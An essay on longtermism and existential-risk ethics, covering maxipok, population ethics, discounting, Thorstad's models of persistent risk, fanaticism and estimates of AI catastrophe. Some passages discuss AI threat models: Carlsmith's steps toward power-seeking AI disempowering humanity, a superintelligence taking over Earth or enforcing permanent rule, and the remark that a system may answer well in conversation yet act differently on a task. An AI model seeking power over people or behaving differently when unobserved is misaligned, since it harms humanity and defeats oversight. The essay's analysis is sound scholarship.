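Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability that we avoid an existential catastrophe, follows from expected value under two simplifying assumptions. Let *P* be that probability, and *K* the average value of the futures in which we avoid catastrophe. The first assumption is that a future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, so the expected value of the whole future is *P* × *K*. The second is that our actions now have little effect on *K*, so the best action is the one that makes *P* as large as possible.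 Anyone who thinks some catastrophes would lead to futures far worse than nothing, or that we can do a lot about *K*, has a reason to depart from the rule.

Bostrom says maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims besides preventing such disasters. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. In the worst case everyone dies soon whatever we do, so maximin implies that we should stop preparing for the future and enjoy ourselves now.

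In 2013 Bostrom again estimated how much life the future could hold, this time giving three figures. The table converts them into lives of a hundred years.

| Where people live | Possible future lives | Expected lives gained by cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth only, a billion at a time | 10^16 | 10^8 |
| Across the accessible universe, in biological bodies | 10^32 | 10^24 |
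| Across the accessible universe, mostly as minds on computers | 10^52 | 10^44 |

For the Earth-only future, he says that such a reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That is correct, since the reduction is worth 10^8 lives and a hundred times a million is also 10^8.

His best-known comparison uses the computer minds, who would live 10^54 years between them, or 10^52 ordinary lives. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and supposes that we cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The paper values this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. But its own inputs give

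10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.

The printed figure is therefore too small by a factor of ten billion, and the passage doesn't explain the gap. His premises support a stronger claim than the one he makes. Still, because such a large error doesn't affect the conclusion, readers may reasonably wonder how much the conclusion depends on the numbers. It depends mainly on his premises about value and his willingness to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous value.

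### Are more lives better?

Bostrom's 2013 calculation assumes, for simplicity, that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. Philosophers have disputed each of these assumptions for decades.

On the total view, adding people whose lives are worth living makes the world better. A world of two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each is therefore better than a world of ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each, because its total is two trillion rather than one trillion, even though its people have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of his career looking for a theory that avoids it. By the same reasoning, 10^52 computer minds, each only just glad to exist, would be better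 than a flourishing Earth that lasts a billion years.

Some utilitarians accept the Repugnant Conclusion and suspect that our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. The known alternatives also have strange consequences. If only average well-being matters, for example, adding happy people makes the world worse whenever they are slightly less happy than everyone else. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement in *Utilitas* saying that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though they didn't all think the conclusion was true.

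Someone can refuse to trade quality of life for numbers and still oppose extinction, because many good lives are better than none. But they have to give up the astronomical figure for how bad extinction would be. If value has a ceiling, so that each additional billion happy people adds less than the one before, extinction may still be the worst thing that could happen, but it needn't be 10^40 times worse than anything else.

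*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a case that makes a ceiling on total value attractive. A hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in freedom and peace, on an unspoilt Earth or elsewhere if they like. Intuitively, no improvement could be large enough to justify swapping a guarantee of this future for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. On the total view, any future more than a thousand times as good would justify the gamble. But a ceiling has the problem that the value of helping people now depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. We might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or whether aliens exist, before deciding what to do today.

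### Do future lives count equally?

Economists often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom's argument works only if the discount rate is very low. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the entire future is worth only about as much as a hundred years like the present one, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. But the same rate implies that one death today is worse than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years' time. Few moral philosophers accept this, and Sidgwick would have rejected it immediately. One can discount for uncertainty about whether later people will exist, but that is a judgement about probability.

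It is much harder to show that people who may never exist count equally, and on a person-affecting view they don't. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or about 240 billion years of life. He put this loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outrank everything else. Extinction would still be the worst disaster by number of deaths, but Parfit's ranking fails on this view, because a war that kills everyone is only about 1 per cent worse than one that kills 99 per cent.

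The usual reply concerns future people whose identities depend on what we do. *Astronomical Waste* notes in a footnote that almost any significant action changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so who is later born. Suppose we use up a resource and people in 2300 live badly as a result. If we had conserved it, other people would have lived in their place. So the people of 2300 are no worse off than they would have been, provided their lives are worth living, and on a strict person-affecting view, we have no reason to conserve anything for them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It has persuaded many philosophers that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

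That isn't enough to establish the total view. We can believe it is better for people in 2300 to live well, if there are any, and still see no reason to make sure that there are. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit appeals to intuition by imagining that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Many would grieve because they had wanted children, but she thinks it would also be bad because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Plenty of people share that intuition, but it doesn't show that the loss grows in proportion to the number of people who would have lived.

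### Can losses be added up?

John Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons. Accepting a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache makes sense because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. If I bear the pain and you get the benefit, nobody experiences the total, and I may still have a valid complaint even if others gain more than I lose.

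The complaint is especially relevant to Bostrom's 2013 paper, where he writes that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than definitely saving a billion lives. Each of those billion people would have a claim to rescue, but the future people weighed against them will never exist to claim anything if we don't act. Someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously would probably save the billion.

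But it is hard to reject adding altogether. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, most of us think the numbers matter, and health ministries add up lives all the time. Some philosophers accept partial aggregation, which adds together harms of similar seriousness but doesn't let any number of headaches outweigh a death. On that approach, the eight billion deaths in an extinction count in full. Whether missing out on existence is a comparable harm, or a harm at all, is the question already raised by the person-affecting view.

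A utilitarian can also reply that adding up value doesn't commit anyone to maximizing it. A doctor may agree that five lives are worth more than one and still refuse to kill a patient for his organs. This is a good reply to the charge that adding up lives justifies murder, but it helps less with the billion people who need rescuing, since letting them die to fund a slightly safer future might break no rule against killing.

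### Is the future good on balance?

All the sums so far assume that future lives will be worth living. In 2003 Bostrom called this a weak assumption, meaning one that is easily met, because people usually think present lives are worthwhile and a civilisation able to cross space should manage at least as well. In 2002 he had admitted that his category of "bangs" depends on it, since extinction would be no disaster if Schopenhauer was right that it would be better not to exist.

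Few people are as pessimistic as Schopenhauer, but even those who are less gloomy can doubt that future lives would add up to more good than bad. Some philosophers give suffering more weight than happiness, or think that no amount of happiness for some can compensate for the torture of others. If a civilisation spreads across a billion galaxies, its prisons could spread too, and suffering might take new forms, in animals or in digital minds with no way to protest. Researchers call the possibility of suffering on that scale an s-risk. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that if the only duty is to minimise suffering, a ruler with a painless way to kill everyone ought to use it. Smart meant this as an objection to that view of duty, and it is still the usual one.

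A more awkward version assumes that value has a ceiling but no floor. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a utopia ten times as large may not seem ten times as good, while a hell ten times as large does seem ten times as bad. If a single flourishing solar system is close to the maximum value, and about 10^22 star systems are within reach, then a chance of cosmic hell only slightly greater than 1 in 10^22 makes human survival bad in expectation. They treat this as a reason to doubt the ceiling, but a reader who is sure of the ceiling could just as well conclude that survival isn't worth the risk.

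A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of a paper, replied that beings able to end their own lives would be unlikely to remain in misery in huge numbers, unless somebody deliberately created their suffering as a threat. That is some comfort, but farm animals already live in large numbers without that choice. Another answer is that we should survive first and decide later, when people may better understand what makes a life good. This works only if those who hold power later care about those who suffer.

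### "Mere ripples"

In 2002, after defining existential risk, Bostrom listed some disasters that fall short of it, including Chernobyl, Bhopal, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He called them tragic for the people immediately affected, but said that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He wrote that they had not significantly changed total human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

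Torres used the phrase in the title of a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and argued that people who think the future is overwhelmingly important might one day use that idea to justify atrocities. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the academic book *Calamity Theory*, objects that slavery and world wars don't register on Bostrom's scale, because they threaten neither all of humanity nor what its potential depends on.

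Balwit accuses Torres of selective quotation in two later essays. Torres quotes the line about priorities one to four without its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit adds that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable disaster as a giant massacre for man but "a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres leaves out, Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both such a disaster and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replies that Balwit worked at Bostrom's institute and was defending her boss. That is true, but the missing words change the meaning regardless.

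The "ripples" passage is harder to defend, because it has no such qualification and conflicts with the theory it seems to illustrate. In his 2003 paper Bostrom explains that an aggregative view does not count one person's welfare for less just because many other people exist. The Second World War killed about 70 million people, and on an aggregative view those deaths are as bad whether humanity numbers two billion or 10^52. A larger future makes extinction worse, but it does not make the war less bad. Only someone who measures disasters as a share of the total would call the war a ripple, and utilitarians have no reason to do that. Bostrom later repeated the image in a popular article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he had founded with Hughes. There he says these disasters had not determined our long-term fate, and leaves out the claim about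 total suffering.

Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, rejected Torres's conclusions but wrote that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". He added that later writers no longer need Bostrom's more unusual assumptions, such as simulated people. Even if humanity never leaves Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammal species, trillions of people are still to come.

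### Strong longtermism without the total view

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2019) argues that in a wide class of decisions, the best option, judged on what we know beforehand, is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, distinguishes this claim about value from a claim about what we should do. The first doesn't establish the second on its own, because people may be free to put their own projects and families ahead of the greater good. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) answers that we are morally required to do longtermist work because its benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can accept that, just as they can accept a duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

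MacAskill and Assadi say that strong longtermism doesn't require utilitarianism, the total view, or even valuing gambles at their expected value. That is plausible, but the priorities that follow from strong longtermism depend on which moral theory a person holds. Some people may see no value in creating happy people but still care how well later people live, whoever they turn out to be. On this view, preventing extinction matters mostly for the sake of people alive now, whereas a permanent tyranny would harm every later generation. An AI that ruled badly for ever would therefore be a greater long-term concern than one that killed everyone, though most people would rank them the other way round.

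So the importance of the far future survives without the total view more easily than the special importance of extinction does.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025) has since questioned, in *Introducing Better Futures*, whether survival should come first even for someone who accepts the arithmetic. He separates Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Flourishing, which is how good the future is if we do avoid them. In an example close to his own views, he supposes that we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and that the future will then be 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Guaranteeing survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible future's value. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival,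 would add an 80 per cent chance of the missing 90 per cent, a gain of 72 per cent, which is 36 times as large.

This compares complete solutions to the two problems, but nobody can completely solve either. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to make progress on, and considers this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two deserve priority "in the same ballpark". His 10 per cent figure also needs defending, because it relies on his view that an ordinary utopia, like our society without its worst flaws, might fall far short of what is possible. People who think value has a low upper limit would put such a utopia near 100 per cent and have little reason to shift effort away from survival.

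He wants society to reach "viatopia", a condition with very low existential risk, many moral views and many options still open. He doesn't propose a blueprint for the best future, but would leave people in viatopia to work out where to go next.

In 2026 MacAskill and Assadi argued directly against maxipok. They split an action's effect into the part that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe and the part that comes from changing the value of the future without one. If *P* and *K* rise or fall to *P*′ and *K*′, the change in expected value is

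(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).

Maxipok uses only the first term. Suppose terrorists with engineered diseases pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and a strong world government would remove it but also lock in some authoritarian control, making all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If the free future is worth 100, the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, but maxipok still recommends it because it removes the risk of extinction.

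One could save the rule by claiming that futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent civilisation might eventually work out what is right and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up space, some using their share well and others badly, which would leave a total in the middle.

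Another defence of ranking extinction as the worst disaster is that the effects of anything less eventually fade. Some argue that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual work a person can, makes this unlikely. Digital minds can copy themselves exactly, store backups and check that their goals haven't changed, so they could enforce a constitution indefinitely. The defence would also have an odd result for people who worry about AI. If only the survival of civilisation matters, there is no reason to prevent machines from killing us and building a civilisation of their own, because that civilisation would still be of human origin.

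MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to look for "grand challenges", which they define as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the division of outer space, and the institutions in charge when AI overtakes people.

Commenters on the forum raised good objections. One said that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules, and that showing some better actions exist doesn't tell anyone how to find them. The same commenter suspected that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave less than a tenth of the future's possible value. If so, they would already count as existential catastrophes, and maxipok would cover them. Another pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would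 have much more trouble agreeing on which values to make permanent.

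## Do the sums hold when risk persists and probabilities are tiny?

Bostrom's largest figures assume that if humanity avoids extinction now, a very long future follows. But humanity would also have to survive the next century. The philosopher David Thorstad grants that future lives count equally and that we can add up their value, but argues that the sums still go wrong if every century brings new dangers.

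### When the danger comes back every century

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by Ord, one of the people he is arguing against. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. We get the first century's value only if we survive it, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. We get the second only if we survive both, with a probability of (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

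*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and can't affect later risks. Surviving this century gives us its value plus the same expected future as before, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. Our action raises the chance of surviving by *f* × *r*, so it adds

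*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

If we halve a 20 per cent risk, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Surviving is worth 5*v*, so the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, a gain of half a century's value. If we halve a 2 per cent risk, the chance of survival rises by only one percentage point, but surviving is worth 50*v*, so the gain is the same. The gains are equal because halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival more, but the future we can expect if we survive is proportionally shorter.

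Half a century of human life is still worth a great deal, perhaps five billion lives. But tiny reductions in risk no longer outweigh everything else. In Thorstad's example, someone cuts this century's risk by a trillionth. If a century contains ten billion lives, that cut is worth a hundredth of one life, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Thorstad then tries assumptions that favour his opponents. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries. The same cut to a 0.2 per cent risk is worth 49,950, so the case for preventing extinction is far stronger for people who think extinction unlikely. If value didn't grow, even cutting the 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century would add only five-ninths of a century. Exponential growth in value can make the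 sum infinite, but Thorstad doesn't think such growth could continue. At 2.1 per cent a year, average income would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

### The time of perils

The large numbers return if risk is high now but soon falls and stays low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Suppose the danger lasts for *N* centuries, this one included, and the risk then drops to *q* per century. Cutting this century's risk by *f* is now worth

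*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows how many centuries of value we gain, under this formula, by halving a 20 per cent risk this century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
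|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 800 | 135 | 15 | 0.5 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, we will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever we do now. If it lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, halving this century's risk is worth about 800,000 centuries. For a cut of one tenth, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent per century, Thorstad's text gives a value of 160 centuries, but his formula and table give 16.

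Superintelligence is the most popular candidate for ending the danger. If its goals were good for people, it might detect engineered plagues, prevent nuclear war and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Thorstad's argument, imagines AI police enforcing treaties for billions of years, and thinks humanity is more than 50 per cent likely to reach a robust state of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, lists five optimists who also expect advanced AI to deal with nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and who therefore think it more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. On this view, never building superintelligence would be dangerous too, because the other risks would continue.

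*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes state risks from transition risks. Nuclear war is a state risk, since it can happen in any year in which countries have nuclear weapons. Building superintelligence may be a transition risk, which mostly disappears once the change is over. The reply also points out that a constant risk looks strange over long periods. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years.

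Other forum commenters argue that survival is evidence of safety. If humanity is still here in eighty centuries, the risk was probably lower than we feared. That is true, but it raises the value of reducing risk now by less than one might expect. Suppose the risk per century never changes and is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The expected future is then about 500 centuries long, nearly all of it from the lower-risk possibility. But halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected future in either case, so it adds half a century when we don't know which is true. Halving it is worth much more only if risk is high now and low later in the same world.

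Thorstad doubts that this will happen. The danger this century comes from new technology, and later technology will presumably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither says much about how. He considers greater unity as an example. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would be protecting twenty times as many people and might value safety twenty times as much. But the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

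A growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise reason for hope. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that in this model risk comes from consumption, but most pessimists worry about technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, which they have not done so far. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, gives another reason for doubt. People who think extinction is likely have less reason to invest in the distant future, including in preventing extinction.

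Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, compared with a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars.

None of this addresses the argument that AI will end the danger, which Thorstad leaves to a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a large omission, since many of his opponents rely mainly on this argument. But to keep people safe for a billion years, a superintelligence would need the power to enforce arrangements that nobody could ever undo, the same power a permanent tyranny would need.

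### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2024) examined particular published estimates in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He had worked through the figures in an earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

Thorstad accuses Bostrom of confusing readers by using cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at some point in a very long period. Even assuming that only a billion people live on Earth at a time, Bostrom valued a cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk per century has to be about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6.) This is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates for the present century, and our descendants would have to keep it that low. If we can change only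 this century's risk, and the risk stays at 20 per cent per century afterwards, the same cut is worth about 50 lives.

The second alleged mistake is ignoring background risk. Preventing a plague does less good if something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, Thorstad raises that to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, but many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme might meet their standards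 for cost-effectiveness even after both corrections.

The last correction is to population estimates, because longtermists often assume that about as many people will live in a place as it could support. MacAskill pictured ten billion people on Earth for another 500 million years. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, about two million times fewer than MacAskill pictured. This projection depends on people making similar choices about children for many centuries, and Thorstad grants that it could be wrong. We also can't infer much from it about digital minds, which make up nearly all of Bostrom's largest estimate.

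### Is a 1 per cent chance enough?

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, accepts much of this but denies that it matters. If there is a 10 per cent chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of a hundred. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that people will want to create as many happy minds as they can, it falls by another factor of a hundred. An estimate of 10^52 lives would still be 10^48 after both reductions.

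Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, defends the general principle that when we are unsure which model of the future is right, a 1 per cent chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high in expectation. If halving today's risk would be worth 800,000 centuries in a time of perils, a 1 per cent chance that we live in one makes halving the risk worth about 8,000 centuries in expectation, even if it would otherwise be worth next to nothing. So Thorstad must do more than call the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive.

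Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that nobody is entitled to assume the 1 per cent. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would give it a probability below 10^−100. The time of perils is more plausible, but it combines several strong claims: that risk is now 10 to 20 per cent, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the combination deserves even one chance in 100,000. He also objects to repeating the move for population and for doubts about moral theory, because each use removes more zeros.

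Chappell answered in the comments that his 1 per cent was only an illustration, and that he was correcting a mistake in Thorstad's published reasoning. He seems right about the mistake, because a hypothesis can be unproven, even improbable, and still account for most of an expected value. But Thorstad's demand for evidence is also reasonable, because the result depends heavily on the probability. At one chance in 10,000, the 800,000 centuries shrink to 80, and at one in ten million they shrink to less than a tenth of a century.

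Another response comes from Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks there is some chance that people will one day create infinite value, and that any such chance, however small, makes the expected value of survival infinite. A commenter replied that every alternative then has infinite expected value too, since some chance of the infinite outcome remains whatever we do. Comparing infinite expected values therefore doesn't help anyone choose between AI safety research and malaria nets.

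### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Bostrom's largest estimate, 10^52 lives, can remain huge after almost any finite correction. If an action has one chance in 10^40 of saving that many lives, it saves a trillion in expectation, a thousand times as many as an action that will certainly save a billion. Most people would save the billion. Philosophers use the name fanaticism for the opposite view, that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism unless value has an upper limit, because a large enough prize can always make up for a smaller probability.

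Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) why this is hard to avoid. In their story, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. This seems a good trade. He keeps offering new swaps, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with about a 2 in 10^22 chance of working, and you die that night.

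If every trade was an improvement, and a series of improvements leaves you with something better, then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept this reckless. Under a timid theory, you should stop trading at some point, which means refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which few philosophers like either.

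Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by arguing that its rivals are worse. His main argument resembles the story of the tickets, but he also gives others. If we reject fanaticism, our choice between two charities may depend on how much good happened in ancient Egypt, a problem that value ceilings also have. We may also have to refuse a gamble until we learn about the distant past, even if we know we would take it whatever we learned. These are serious problems, but accepting fanaticism means giving our money to anyone who can describe a big enough prize and can't quite be proved wrong.

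A simpler proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of around one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton one in two quadrillion. Any exact threshold is hard to justify, as is the idea that a prize should lose all its value when its probability falls just below the line. The answer can also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we face ten million independent hazards, each with a one in ten million chance of killing us, we would ignore every one under Borel's threshold, even though the chance that at least one kills us is 63 per cent.

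In their defence of strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill replied that the probabilities they rely on aren't that small. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. People wear seat belts to avoid smaller risks than that. A one in 100,000 chance is close to Condorcet's threshold and well above the other two. A $1,000 donation has a much smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe, perhaps one in 10^11, so a follower of Borel might approve of the $1 billion programme but not of any such donation to it.

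### How good are the probabilities for AI?

If Greaves and MacAskill's figure is right, the case for spending on AI safety holds even if future generations count for nothing. One chance in 100,000 of saving the eight billion people now alive is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is a little worse than one of the best charities in the world, which saves a life for roughly $5,000 by providing malaria nets. Thorstad's models don't contradict this, and he allows that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today. But the one in 100,000 is a guess, and it depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

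Many people give that a high probability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites estimates of 20 per cent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Ord's estimate is 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more. The share rose to 51 per cent when the question was worded differently.

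These people were not all estimating the same thing. Amodei was talking about something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could leave most people alive. No one can check the numbers against past cases, and Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of total existential risk "rely heavily on subjective judgment". The estimates are evidence that many well-informed people are worried, some of whom know a lot about how AI systems work, though that knowledge doesn't make them good at predicting how society will respond to those systems.

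A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought together experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several tests, so a good record on other subjects may be weak evidence of accuracy about AI.

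Some researchers explain how they reached their estimates. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. In his account, by 2070 it becomes possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals (65 per cent), and there are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent). Systems with the right goals prove much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use (40 per cent). Some of the faulty systems seek power over people in damaging ways (65 per cent), this ends with humanity losing control completely (40 per cent), and the loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Halving each of them brings the result below 0.1 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

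Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the steps in Carlsmith's argument about faulty goals and power-seeking. He agrees that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, but argues that a small error, such as caring slightly too much about green tea, wouldn't make a system dangerous. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that would disempower all of humanity to get what they want. The usual reason for expecting such systems is that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money would help with most of his goals too, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things as well. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence, since a system can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently when it has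 a task to complete. His stronger point is that Carlsmith has to show how bad the faults will be, not only that there will be some.

For most practical purposes, people don't have to settle whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.38 per cent. Even the lower figure means about 30 million expected deaths among people now alive, which would justify a lot of research. But the estimate matters much more for proposals to delay AI for decades, because a long delay could also lead to deaths.

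## What does the idea assume about technological progress?

Whether delaying advanced AI would lead to more deaths depends on what the AI could do for people and on whether anyone can delay it. Writers on existential risk often fail to separate the claims that very advanced technology is possible, that somebody will build it unless something stops them, that reaching it would be good, and that never reaching it would be a catastrophe. None of these four claims follows from the others. For example, cloning a human is probably possible, but nobody is confirmed to have done it, and few people think the absence of human clones is a catastrophe.

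### From possible to inevitable

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) recommends judging what is possible by "theoretical applied science", Eric Drexler's name for using known physical laws and computer simulations to study machines that nobody can build yet. Bostrom admits that this method doesn't always give a clear answer. It probably works better for rockets than for minds, because engineers can use physics to calculate how much thrust a rocket needs, but they have no comparable theory of what a mind needs. *Insidious Imaginaries*, by the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025), objects that nobody knows whether computation can reproduce human intelligence, and that Bostrom treats superintelligence as so obviously plausible that he doesn't need to explain why. The human brain shows that a physical object can be intelligent, but not that a computer can do everything a brain does. That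 doubt gets weaker as AI systems take over more intellectual work.

Bostrom's early reason for expecting such technology soon was the pace of change. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he wrote that scientific knowledge had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and that processor speeds doubled about every 18 months. But a trend like this doesn't guarantee any particular invention. In 2009 he proposed a more careful principle, the Technological Completion Conjecture, which states that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research and development do not effectively cease. He argued that funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but that instruments and general understanding keep improving, so even a neglected technology eventually takes only a tiny effort to develop.

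Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however much effort people made, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. The conjecture doesn't specify when people will gain a capability or imply that they will use it. Bostrom also doesn't claim that research has to continue. He allows that if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution, and he had written in 2002 that progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us".

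### Is more technology better?

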